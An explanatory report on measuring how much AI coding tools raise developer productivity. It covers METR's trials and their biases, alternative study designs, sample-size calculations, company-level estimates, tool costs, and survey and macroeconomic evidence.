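METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools would change the result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the outcome. Ten developers returned from the first trial, and 47 new ones came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and younger. The developers earned $50 an hour and supplied more than 800 tasks. As before, they described each task before learning whether they could use AI on it.

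The table gives both trials, with the equivalent change in tasks per hour.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval | Change in tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. The change between trials is better supported than either estimate, because the results for the original group and the ten developers who returned differ by about 2.3 standard errors (on a logarithmic scale, treating the trials as independent). Some of that change could still be due to differences in the tasks or in which developers returned.

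METR (2026) considers these figures an unreliable guide to what AI does for developers now, mainly because of who and what went missing.

Some developers refused to take part, and more than before told METR that they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks of their own choosing. If AI helps these developers more than those who take part, the trial understates the time saved. It probably does, but nobody knows by how much. The first trial showed that people who expect a large saving may not get one, and some developers might refuse simply because working by hand has become unpleasant.

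Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. This also makes the trial underestimate the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40. The true average saving is 30%. If the developer submits only the first 60, the trial will find 10%, however carefully it randomises.

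Lower pay probably made both problems worse. Someone who expects to lose an afternoon by working without AI may accept that for $150 an hour but not for $50. Because METR cut the pay and tested newer tools at the same time, it can't tell how much each contributed to developers' refusals. Based on interviews and surveys, it believes higher expectations of AI mattered more.

Agents also made time harder to measure. While an agent worked on one task, developers often turned to another, and some found it hard to say how long either had taken. This could bias the results in either direction. A developer who supervises two tasks for an hour and records an hour for each has counted the same hour twice, which makes AI look slower than it is. Recording only the minutes spent typing instructions leaves out the time spent waiting and switching between tasks, so AI looks faster than it is.

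Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mostly abandon the long tasks, the finished ones make work without AI look faster than it is. For example, four tasks that take 1, 2, 3 and 10 hours average 4 hours, but the average falls to 2 if the developer abandons the longest.

Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests or how much documentation it included, depended on whether they could use AI. Tasks that took the same time may therefore not have produced work of the same quality. Others said they now chose different kinds of tasks that suited AI, so the hours saved on those tasks might not reflect much additional value.

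METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates. This seems right, since refusals, withheld tasks and abandoned tasks all lower the estimates. METR also says only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which limits the bias, but the missing developers are likely to include the heaviest AI users.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's public data to guess how large the bias might be. Across the whole sample, tasks took about 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who benefited most saved an estimated 25%. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the average saving to 20%.

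TFD deliberately leaned towards high figures and doesn't present the 20% as a best guess. The true figure could still be higher, because developers kept tasks with very large time savings out of the trial, and those savings could be more extreme than anything in the data. For example, a task that takes 2 hours instead of 20 is a 90% saving.

### What can replace a group without AI

The most direct alternative is to let everyone use AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further on new data). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making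 them about 1.8 times as fast.

This design removes the main reason to refuse to take part, and because the researchers choose the task, nobody can hold back the ones where AI helps most. But it measures only the step from one model to the next. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast as working by hand, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast on this task. If Opus 4.6 did nothing for them, the figure would be 1.8. The pilot can't distinguish between these cases. It also used a single task that a computer can score, and current models do well on such tasks. Progress on an optimisation task also often slows as the easy improvements run out, and a modest advantage in the result can then look like a large saving in hours.

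Researchers can still estimate the speed-up over working without AI by timing only people who use it and estimating how long the same tasks would take a person alone. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes doing this for each new model with about 50 tasks that take an assisted person an hour on average, at a cost of about $10,000. Nobody has to work without AI, but the result depends heavily on the estimated times, which can be weak. METR's time horizons also rely on such estimates, and METR had measured the human time for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set. If the estimates are twice as long as the true times, the apparent speed-up will also be twice the true one.

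Staggered access suits a company better. A random part of the workforce gets a new tool now, and everyone else keeps their current tools until they get it on a fixed later date. Few people mind waiting three months for an upgrade, but many would object to losing AI altogether. The comparison ends when the last group gets the tool, so it can't detect gains that take longer than the wait to appear. A short wait also leaves little to compare, as with the manufacturer's weekly waves in the Copilot trials. The manufacturer would have learned much more from two groups with a gap of several months. Chen and Stratton made a similar comparison between companies that adopted agents at different times, but the order wasn't random, as it can be when a single company staggers access among its own teams.

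Randomising tasks instead of people, as METR did, compares each developer with themselves, so a trial needs far fewer people. However, it gives developers a reason to choose tasks strategically, and what they learn from AI on one task can carry over to the next. Randomising developers removes much of the incentive to choose tasks strategically, but METR points out that it makes refusals worse, because some people would have to work without AI all the time. These objections are much weaker when both groups have AI. A developer has little reason to hold a task back if the worst outcome is using last year's agent, although someone who strongly prefers the new one might still do so.

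METR has also considered shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which should persuade more people to take part. They would cost more and show less about ordinary working life.

Surveys don't need a comparison group, because respondents make the comparison themselves. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had changed their work. It asked about speed (how long their tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful their work had become). The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the question.

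People's answers about speed and value differ because AI leads them to do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, and report a huge gain in speed. But without AI they might not have made the chart, and it may have hardly improved their project. Employers should care more about the gain in value, though it is harder for people to judge.

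Both answers are probably too high. METR examined seven respondents who had put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see published work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew that developers' beliefs had differed from the measured results in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, which could mean that they were better calibrated or just more cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The median respondent also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when METR measured a loss of speed among open-source developers. The groups and questions differ, so this doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but it doesn't support their recollections either.

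A survey can still show change if the same people answer the same question every few months and their errors stay roughly constant. METR also suggests asking managers about their teams instead of asking individuals about themselves.

### Designing a company's own trial

Companies are now mostly deciding whether to pay for a better agent, give more people access to it or let it work unsupervised, rather than whether their developers should use AI at all. The comparison group should therefore keep working as the company would if it decided against the change.

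Next, the company must choose whether to randomise tasks, people or teams. If developers mostly finish their tasks alone and the team can list those tasks in advance, it can randomise tasks and get a precise estimate from a few dozen people. If the tool changes how people organise their whole week, as agents tend to, it should randomise people. If colleagues review one another's code, it should randomise teams that have separate review queues. Otherwise, developers with the new agent might fill a shared queue with pull requests, which would delay the comparison group's work and make the agent look better than it is.

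The control group should not get the new tool until the trial ends. Microsoft opened Copilot to everyone early because developers in its control group kept asking for it. A company can reduce that pressure by keeping the wait short, announcing at the start when everyone will get the tool, and letting people keep the tools they already use. It should also record which tools each person uses, including AI tools the company didn't buy. If someone in the control group borrows a colleague's account, the analyst should still count that person in the control group, then adjust the estimate for the smaller difference in use between the groups.

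In a trial that randomises tasks, the company should list the tasks before assignment and track each one until the developer finishes it or records giving up. Analysts can then count how many tasks each group finished within, say, two weeks. An average time per finished task would leave out the unfinished ones.

Before anyone sees results, the company should write down its one main outcome measure, its method of analysis, how long the trial will run, and how it will handle extreme weeks, such as the one with 892 pull requests. The method can change the result substantially, as it did for Microsoft, where Cui and colleagues estimated an effect of 10.5% or 27.4% depending on how they weighted the weeks. The plan should also state whether people get new models that come out during the trial. Allowing updates gives a more useful result than freezing the version, which tests a tool that is going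 out of date, but the result is less clean because the tool changes partway through.

A trial should record finished tasks, releases, hours spent on review, reverts and reported bugs as well as pull requests, because most of the gain in code may never reach customers. It should keep recording them for some weeks after the last code is written, since bugs take time to appear.

Developers in the trial should not have a target for the outcome it measures. Giving both groups the same target would still bias the comparison, because an agent makes it easier to split one piece of work into three pull requests, and the group with the agent would gain more from doing so. He and colleagues saw little sign of this at the company with the doubling target, but they could check only because they had every pull request and its size. It is safer to keep individual results away from managers and out of pay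 reviews, and to tell developers so before the trial starts.

At the end of the experiment, the company can easily ask participants how much faster they think the tool made them. Comparing their answers with the measured effect shows how far the company can trust its next staff survey.

### How many developers a trial needs

A trial that is too small will probably miss a real gain, and its managers may then conclude that the tool doesn't work. By convention, a trial should have 80% power, meaning that if the effect is as large as expected, the result will be statistically significant four times out of five. For two groups of equal size, the number of observations each group needs is approximately

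n = 16 × σ² ÷ δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the difference the trial should be able to detect. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Before Microsoft's trial, developers in its control group averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49. To detect a 10% rise, or 0.086 pull requests a week, each group needs 16 × 1.49² ÷ 0.086², or about 4,800 developer-weeks, which is 400 developers for 12 weeks.

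That would be enough only if every week were independent of the others, but a developer who is productive in one week is usually productive in the next. If σ² is the variance of a single week and the correlation between any two weeks is ρ, then 12 weeks from one person need

1 + (12 − 1) × ρ

times as many observations. With a correlation of 0.3, chosen for illustration, the multiplier is 4.3 and each group needs more than 1,700 developers.

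The company can recover most of this loss by comparing each developer's output with their own output in the 12 weeks before the trial, using records it already has. This removes most of the lasting differences between people. With the same correlation of 0.3, adjusting for earlier output lowers the multiplier from 4.3 to about 1.3 and the number of developers needed to about 515 in each group.

If the company randomises teams, it also needs a larger sample, because teammates tend to have busy and quiet spells at the same time. For teams of six, with a correlation of 0.05 between teammates after the other adjustment, the sample size is multiplied by 1 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.25. That gives about 640 developers in each group, or nearly 1,300 in total. The table repeats the calculation for other effect sizes.

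| Rise in pull requests from the offer | Developer-weeks per group, uncorrected | Developers per group for 12 weeks, uncorrected | Developers per group for 12 weeks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19,200 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| 10% | 4,800 | 400 | 640 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 100 | 160 |
| 30% | 530 | 45 | 70 |

Halving the effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it. These are effects of offering the tool, so low take-up makes them smaller and increases the sample needed. In the early weeks at Microsoft, when use was 18 percentage points higher in the offered group than in the control group, a tool that raised users' output by 26% would have raised the offered group's average by less than 5%. A company that trains people and waits until most of them use the tool before measuring output can run a much smaller trial than one that only sends an email.

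Under the same assumptions, a company that splits 500 developers evenly by team could reliably detect a rise of about 16% or more. With 100 developers, the rise would have to be at least about 36%. Results in other companies suggest that a good agent could raise pull requests by more than 16%, but the gain in finished work is likely to be smaller, and a trial of 500 people could easily fail to detect it.

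A smaller company would do better to randomise tasks. Judging by the width of the interval for the 47 new developers in METR's second trial, that design could reliably detect a time saving of about 16%, equivalent to 19% more tasks an hour. Having 47 people record their time on each task therefore gave roughly as much precision as counting 500 people's pull requests for 12 weeks. METR's trial went wrong because of the condition without AI, so a company that compares two AI tools, and lists the tasks before assigning them, can keep most of the precision without asking anyone to work without AI.

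## Working out an estimate for a particular company

A company's own trial is the best guide to what an AI tool will do there, but it takes months, and managers usually have to set a budget sooner. Until they have results, they must borrow an estimate from other companies' developers. That takes six steps:

1. Name the outcome. Code, delivered features, lower costs and higher revenue are different outcomes, and an estimate for one is usually wrong for the others.
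2. Find a study whose tool, tasks and staff resemble the company's own.
3. Adjust for take-up, unless the published figure already averages in people who don't use the tool.
4. Apply pass-through if the study counted something earlier than the outcome the company wants, such as pull requests instead of features.
5. Subtract the costs.
6. State a range, because every earlier step adds uncertainty.

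The second step needs the most judgement. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised pull requests by 44% in newer projects and 12% in older ones. If those figures held elsewhere, a company that does 60% of its work in old code could expect an increase of about 25% (0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 44). The tool matters at least as much as the age of the code, since the 26% figure comes from autocomplete, and agents seem to raise pull requests by far more.

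Suppose a company has 1,000 developers, 70% of whom will use the tool. There are three ways to estimate its productivity gain, each starting from a different kind of study.

### Starting from the pooled trials

If 70% of developers use the tool and each gets the 26% increase found in the Copilot trials, the company's pull requests rise by 26% × 0.7, or about 18%. Multiplying the ends of the confidence interval by 0.7 gives a range of 4% to 32%.

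That range is too narrow for planning because it describes the average company. The wider of the two prediction intervals that seemed sensible for a fourth company, −25% to 85%, gives a range of −18% to 60%.

The 70% should also include everyone who has tried the tool, as in the trials. If it includes only people who use the tool every week, 18% is probably too low.

The comparison is with a company where nobody uses AI, and few companies are like that now. He and colleagues cite a 2026 Stack Overflow survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI daily. If 60% of the invented company's developers already use a similar tool and the purchase raises that to 70%, the gain is 26% × 0.1, or less than 3%.

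### Starting from whole companies

In the August version of Chen and Stratton's study, companies that adopted agents produced 23% more pull requests and probably finished at most 12% more issues.

These figures need no adjustment for take-up, because the average already includes developers who didn't use the tool. Multiplying 23% by the invented company's 70% take-up would count the non-users twice and give 16%. An adjustment makes sense only if take-up at the invented company differs from take-up in the study. If take-up in the study had been 50%, for example, the right multiplier would be 70/50, and the estimate would rise to 32%.

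The figure for issues needs no pass-through adjustment either, because it already counts finished work. If the 1,000 developers close 20,000 issues a year, the August data are consistent with anything from no increase to about 2,400 more. The later version of the study estimates a 13.7% rise, which would be about 2,740 more.

### Starting from time saved

The third way takes a time saving from the laboratory and applies it only to the hours that developers spend coding, as with the web server exercise. If coding fills 30% of the week and the tool halves the time it takes, the same work takes 70% + 15% = 85% of a week, and output is multiplied by

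1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.15) = 1.18

which is an 18% gain. Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster.

The 18% estimated here is the gain for a developer who uses the tool for all their coding, and it matches the 18% from the pooled trials only by coincidence. With 70% take-up, the company's gain is about 12%.

The 30% is close to one published estimate. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) asked 21 developers at the software company SAP how they divide a normal week. On average, the developers said they spend 29% of it writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. The sample is small, and the developers estimated their own hours.

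Other estimates are much lower. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 484 Microsoft developers, who spent about 11% of their previous week coding. The survey took place during a company-wide push on security, and only 8% of the developers invited completed it. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites surveys by the research firm IDC and the software company Atlassian that both found 16%. It also cites a figure of more than 60% when coding includes debugging and refactoring (tidying existing code).

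Most of this disagreement is about what counts as coding, and the choice greatly affects the answer. The Microsoft survey listed 16 activities, with refactoring, writing tests and debugging as separate items, so little remained under coding itself. The table shows the gain for a developer who uses the tool, before adjusting for take-up. It uses the 21% saving that Paradis and colleagues measured at Google, and its last column shows the largest possible gain from faster coding.

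| Work that gets faster | Share of week | 21% less time | Half the time | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Microsoft survey | 11% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| Coding, IDC and Atlassian surveys | 16% | 3% | 9% | 19% |
| Writing code, SAP | 29% | 6% | 17% | 41% |
| Writing code, debugging and running tests, SAP | 53% | 13% | 36% | 114% |

The share of the week and the time saving have to cover the same activities. The programmers in the 2023 Copilot trial had to write a program that passed twelve tests, so their 56% saving includes debugging as well as typing. Applying that saving to an 11% share that excludes debugging would understate the gain. But applying it to all debugging at a company would probably overstate the gain, since finding a fault in a million lines of old code is much harder than fixing a newly written web server.

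The calculation also assumes that developers spend all the saved time on more work. In the 30% example, a developer with a 40-hour week saves six hours. If only three of those hours go into more work, output rises by 37/34, or 9%, and the company's gain falls from 12% to 6%.

### Why the answers must not be multiplied

All three results estimate the same thing, the effect of giving developers an AI tool, so they can't be multiplied together as if they were separate improvements. Doing that would wrongly give 1.18 × 1.23 × 1.18 = 1.71, a 71% gain.

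A less obvious mistake is to multiply the 26% by the share of the job spent coding. The trials measured pull requests per week, and those weeks included meetings, reviews and other work, so the 26% already accounts for time not spent coding. A developer who goes from 2 pull requests a week to 2.52 has gained 26% with that other work included. If coding is 30% of the job, multiplying by 0.3 would reduce the estimate to 8%, or 5% with 70% take-up, because it discounts for non-coding time twice.

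The 56% from the laboratory does need the coding share, because it covers only the hours spent on the exercise.

We can still check the results against one another. If coding takes 30% of the week, faster coding alone would raise weekly output by 26% only if coding time fell by 69%, which is more than the laboratory exercise found. If the tool also speeds up debugging and testing, and the three activities together take 53% of the week, a 39% cut in that time would be enough. So either Copilot helped with more than writing code, or developers submitted smaller pull requests, or the true gain was below 26%. If coding takes only 11% of the week, even eliminating coding time entirely would not raise output by 26%.

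The next table compares the three methods for the invented company. The estimate from the pooled trials is the 18% multiplied by the pass-through of 0.38 from Chen and Stratton's later data, although that pass-through is for agents, not autocomplete.

| Starting point | Question it answers | Pull requests | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled trials | How much more code do developers submit with autocomplete than with no AI? | +18% | about +7% |
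| Whole companies | What happens on average when a company adopts agents? | +23% | 0% to +14% |
| Time saved | How much could the company gain if coding took half as long? | not estimated | +6% to +12% |

The last row needs no pass-through because the formula already holds the rest of the developer's week constant. However, the formula omits time spent waiting for colleagues, such as reviewers with long queues.

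A reasonable estimate for this company is a rise of about 7% in finished work, though anything between zero and 15% would be unsurprising. The gain may be larger with newer agents, or smaller if developers already use AI.

### What the tool costs

Suppose each developer costs the company $200,000 a year in pay and overheads, or $200 million for all 1,000. If finished work rises by 7%, the company gets additional work that would otherwise have cost it $14 million a year. This is a saving only if the company wanted the extra work or can manage with fewer people.

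Licences are a small part of the cost. Larridin, a software vendor, estimates that a year's licences for 1,000 developers cost $228,000 for GitHub Copilot Business and $384,000 for the standard team plan of the code editor Cursor.

Usage charges matter more, because companies pay for many agents by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, a guide for customers of its agent Claude Code, put the average cost at $50 to $60 per developer per month. Anthropic now puts it at $150 to $250, and at about $13 for each day a developer uses the agent. It also warns that teams of agents can use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session.

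Heavy users pay far more. He and colleagues report that Claude Code cost $42 per developer per month in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026 at the company with the doubling target, which set no spending limits. These averages cover everyone who submitted pull requests, so they need no adjustment for take-up.

In the table, finished work is valued at $200 million a year and every developer has a Cursor licence. In the "average use" column, 700 developers also each use $200 of Claude Code a month, which brings the total cost to $2.1 million a year. In the "heavy use" column, Claude Code spending averages $856 a month across all 1,000 developers, and the total is $10.7 million a year.

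| Rise in finished work | Value, $ million | Net gain, average use | Net gain, heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −2.1 | −10.7 |
| 3% | 6 | 3.9 | −4.7 |
| 7% | 14 | 11.9 | 3.3 |
| 15% | 30 | 27.9 | 19.3 |

The company breaks even with a 1% gain at average use and a little over 5% at heavy use. Average use is therefore a fairly safe purchase even if most of the published gains turn out to be too high, while heavy use pays off only if the gain is at least near the middle of the range. Use and gain aren't fully independent, though, since developers who use more AI may also finish more.

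How much more they finish is uncertain. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, a developer-software company, for five weeks. When an engineer's token spending doubled from one week to another, their commits were about 10% higher. If about a fifth of a gain in commits reaches finished software, as in the GitHub data for interactive agents, finished software would rise by about 2%. For a developer who costs $200,000 a year, that is worth just over $300 a month, which would cover the cost of doubling a $200 monthly bill but not an $856 one.

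This comparison could be wrong in either direction. Engineers chose how much to spend, so a busy week may have caused both the spending and the commits. Commits also leave out much of what agents do. In almost nine out of ten cases where technical staff at JetBrains rated an agent, they had used it for work other than writing code, such as research or planning.

Usage is also hard to budget for. Among weeks in the study with a similar number of commits, those at the 90th percentile of token use took at least 39 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. A forecast based on a pilot with ten developers could therefore be several times too high or too low. Agarwal and colleagues note that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months.

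Engineers' time costs more than tokens, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, and review takes up a growing share of it. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft's developers spent about 5% of their week on review. Woodruff reports from Chen and Stratton's later data that review labour rose by 43%. The same increase from a 5% base would take another 2% of developers' time at the invented company, worth about $4 million a year.

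Whether to subtract that $4 million depends on which outcome the company measures. If it values additional pull requests, it should subtract the time needed to review them. If it counts finished work per developer, the hours those developers spent reviewing have already lowered the count, so subtracting the cost would be another double count. New reviewers and paid AI review tools are separate expenses in either case.

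None of these studies estimates the cost of later repairs. He and colleagues looked for early signs of trouble and found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. They couldn't tell which fix belonged to which change, and their data wouldn't show problems that appear after a year. For the company, each 1% of its developers' time spent on additional repairs costs $2 million a year, so at average use, these repairs would have to take almost 6% of their time to cancel a 7% gain.

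### What companies and workers report

Companies' own reports give much smaller numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, around the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. The result implies that AI raised revenue per worker by 0.6% in 2025, with 1.8% expected for 2026.

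When executives estimated the gain in output per worker directly, they gave higher figures, averaging 1.8% for 2025 and 3.0% for 2026 in the March version of the study by Baslandze and colleagues.

The survey's 0.6% gain covers all employees, while the invented company's 7% covers only its developers, so the two figures can be consistent. If the 1,000 developers work for a company with 10,000 employees and produce a tenth of its value, a 7% gain in their output raises the company's total by 0.7%. Spending also differs, with the typical large firm in the survey expecting to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, against at least $2,000 per developer at the invented company.

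The figures are rough because the executives chose from bands such as "1 to 5%", which the researchers converted to midpoints, and had to judge how much of a change in revenue was due to AI. Few companies could separate a 0.6% effect from everything else that happened in a year, so the survey is better evidence that the gains were small than that they were 0.6%.

Evidence from workers points the same way. For the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, reviewed surveys from several countries:

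| Survey | Time saved by users | Time saved across all workers | Effect on output or pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 5,512 workers | 3.8% of active working time | 1.4% of hours | little link between time saved and output |
| United States | 5.4% of weekly hours | 1.4% of hours | not given |
| Denmark | about 3% of hours | not given | no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours |

In Korea, the share of time workers spent on leisure while at work rose by 1.3 percentage points. This is direct evidence against assuming that people put all the time they save into more work. It supports using the lower end of the 6% to 12% range above, although it doesn't show what developers do, since most workers in the survey have other jobs.

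Merola and colleagues also describe a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, and more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. For part of that period, the tools were much weaker and fewer people used them, so these results provide little evidence about agents. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

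### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists face the same problem when they try to estimate national growth from task-level gains. Acemoglu's calculation, the best known, works much like the one for the invented company. Its first step multiplies a 27% saving in labour costs by 0.57, which is labour's share of the cost of the affected work (not the share of jobs exposed to AI), to get a total saving of about 15%.

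The next step is to multiply that saving by the share of the economy in which AI can do the work. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) explains that Hulten's theorem allows this, because a saving in one activity raises national productivity in proportion to that activity's size. Acemoglu estimates a gain of less than 0.66% over ten years, which implies that the affected tasks make up 4% to 5% of the economy.

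Estimates disagree more over the share of tasks AI affects than over the experimental results. Replacing Acemoglu's 27% with Coupé and Wu's two averages, 16.7% and 7.4%, lowers the ten-year gain to 0.4% or 0.2%. The share of affected tasks depends on what AI can do, which has changed a lot since Acemoglu wrote. With a similar method, the economists Aghion and Bunel got 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, according to Baslandze and colleagues. The top of that range would be a gain of about 13% over ten years.

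A company can't use these national figures as its own forecast, because they average over barbers, builders and farmers, and the company already knows what share of its work is software.

### Gains that arrive late

Computers brought little measurable gain until companies reorganised, and AI may follow the same path. Fruits and Stout call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Measured productivity stalls or falls while companies pay for new processes and training, then rises as the investment produces returns.

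Baslandze and colleagues see signs of this lag in their survey. In all four sectors they studied, the gains that executives reported for 2025 were close to those implied by expected revenue and employment for 2026, as if revenue followed about a year later. But the 2026 figures were forecasts, and executives who overestimated AI's effect in 2025 may have expected revenue to catch up. In METR's first trial, developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

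There is better evidence from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 with almost a decade of performance data. At first, a factory one standard deviation higher on the paper's index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. An instrumental-variables estimate gives a loss of about 44%, but it applies only to businesses whose adoption depended on having staff with AI skills, and the researchers don't regard it as typical. Among businesses that survived, early adopters later grew faster.

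At older factories, about half of the fall in productivity came from abandoning structured management practices that had worked well. Younger firms lost less. A software company that drops its review rules to keep up with its agents might be making a similar mistake, although this is conjecture. The factories used predictive systems, not generative AI, and they had to reorganise machines and stock as well as people.

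The J-curve is a reason to expect the invented company's gain to fall in the lower part of the range in the first year, while developers are learning and review rules are changing. It is a weaker reason to expect a gain in the upper part later. The J-curve can also be used to excuse almost any disappointing result, because a tool that will never become worthwhile looks the same in its first year as one that will become worthwhile in its third. A company can guard against this by writing down, before it buys the tool, how much finished work should increase and by what date.
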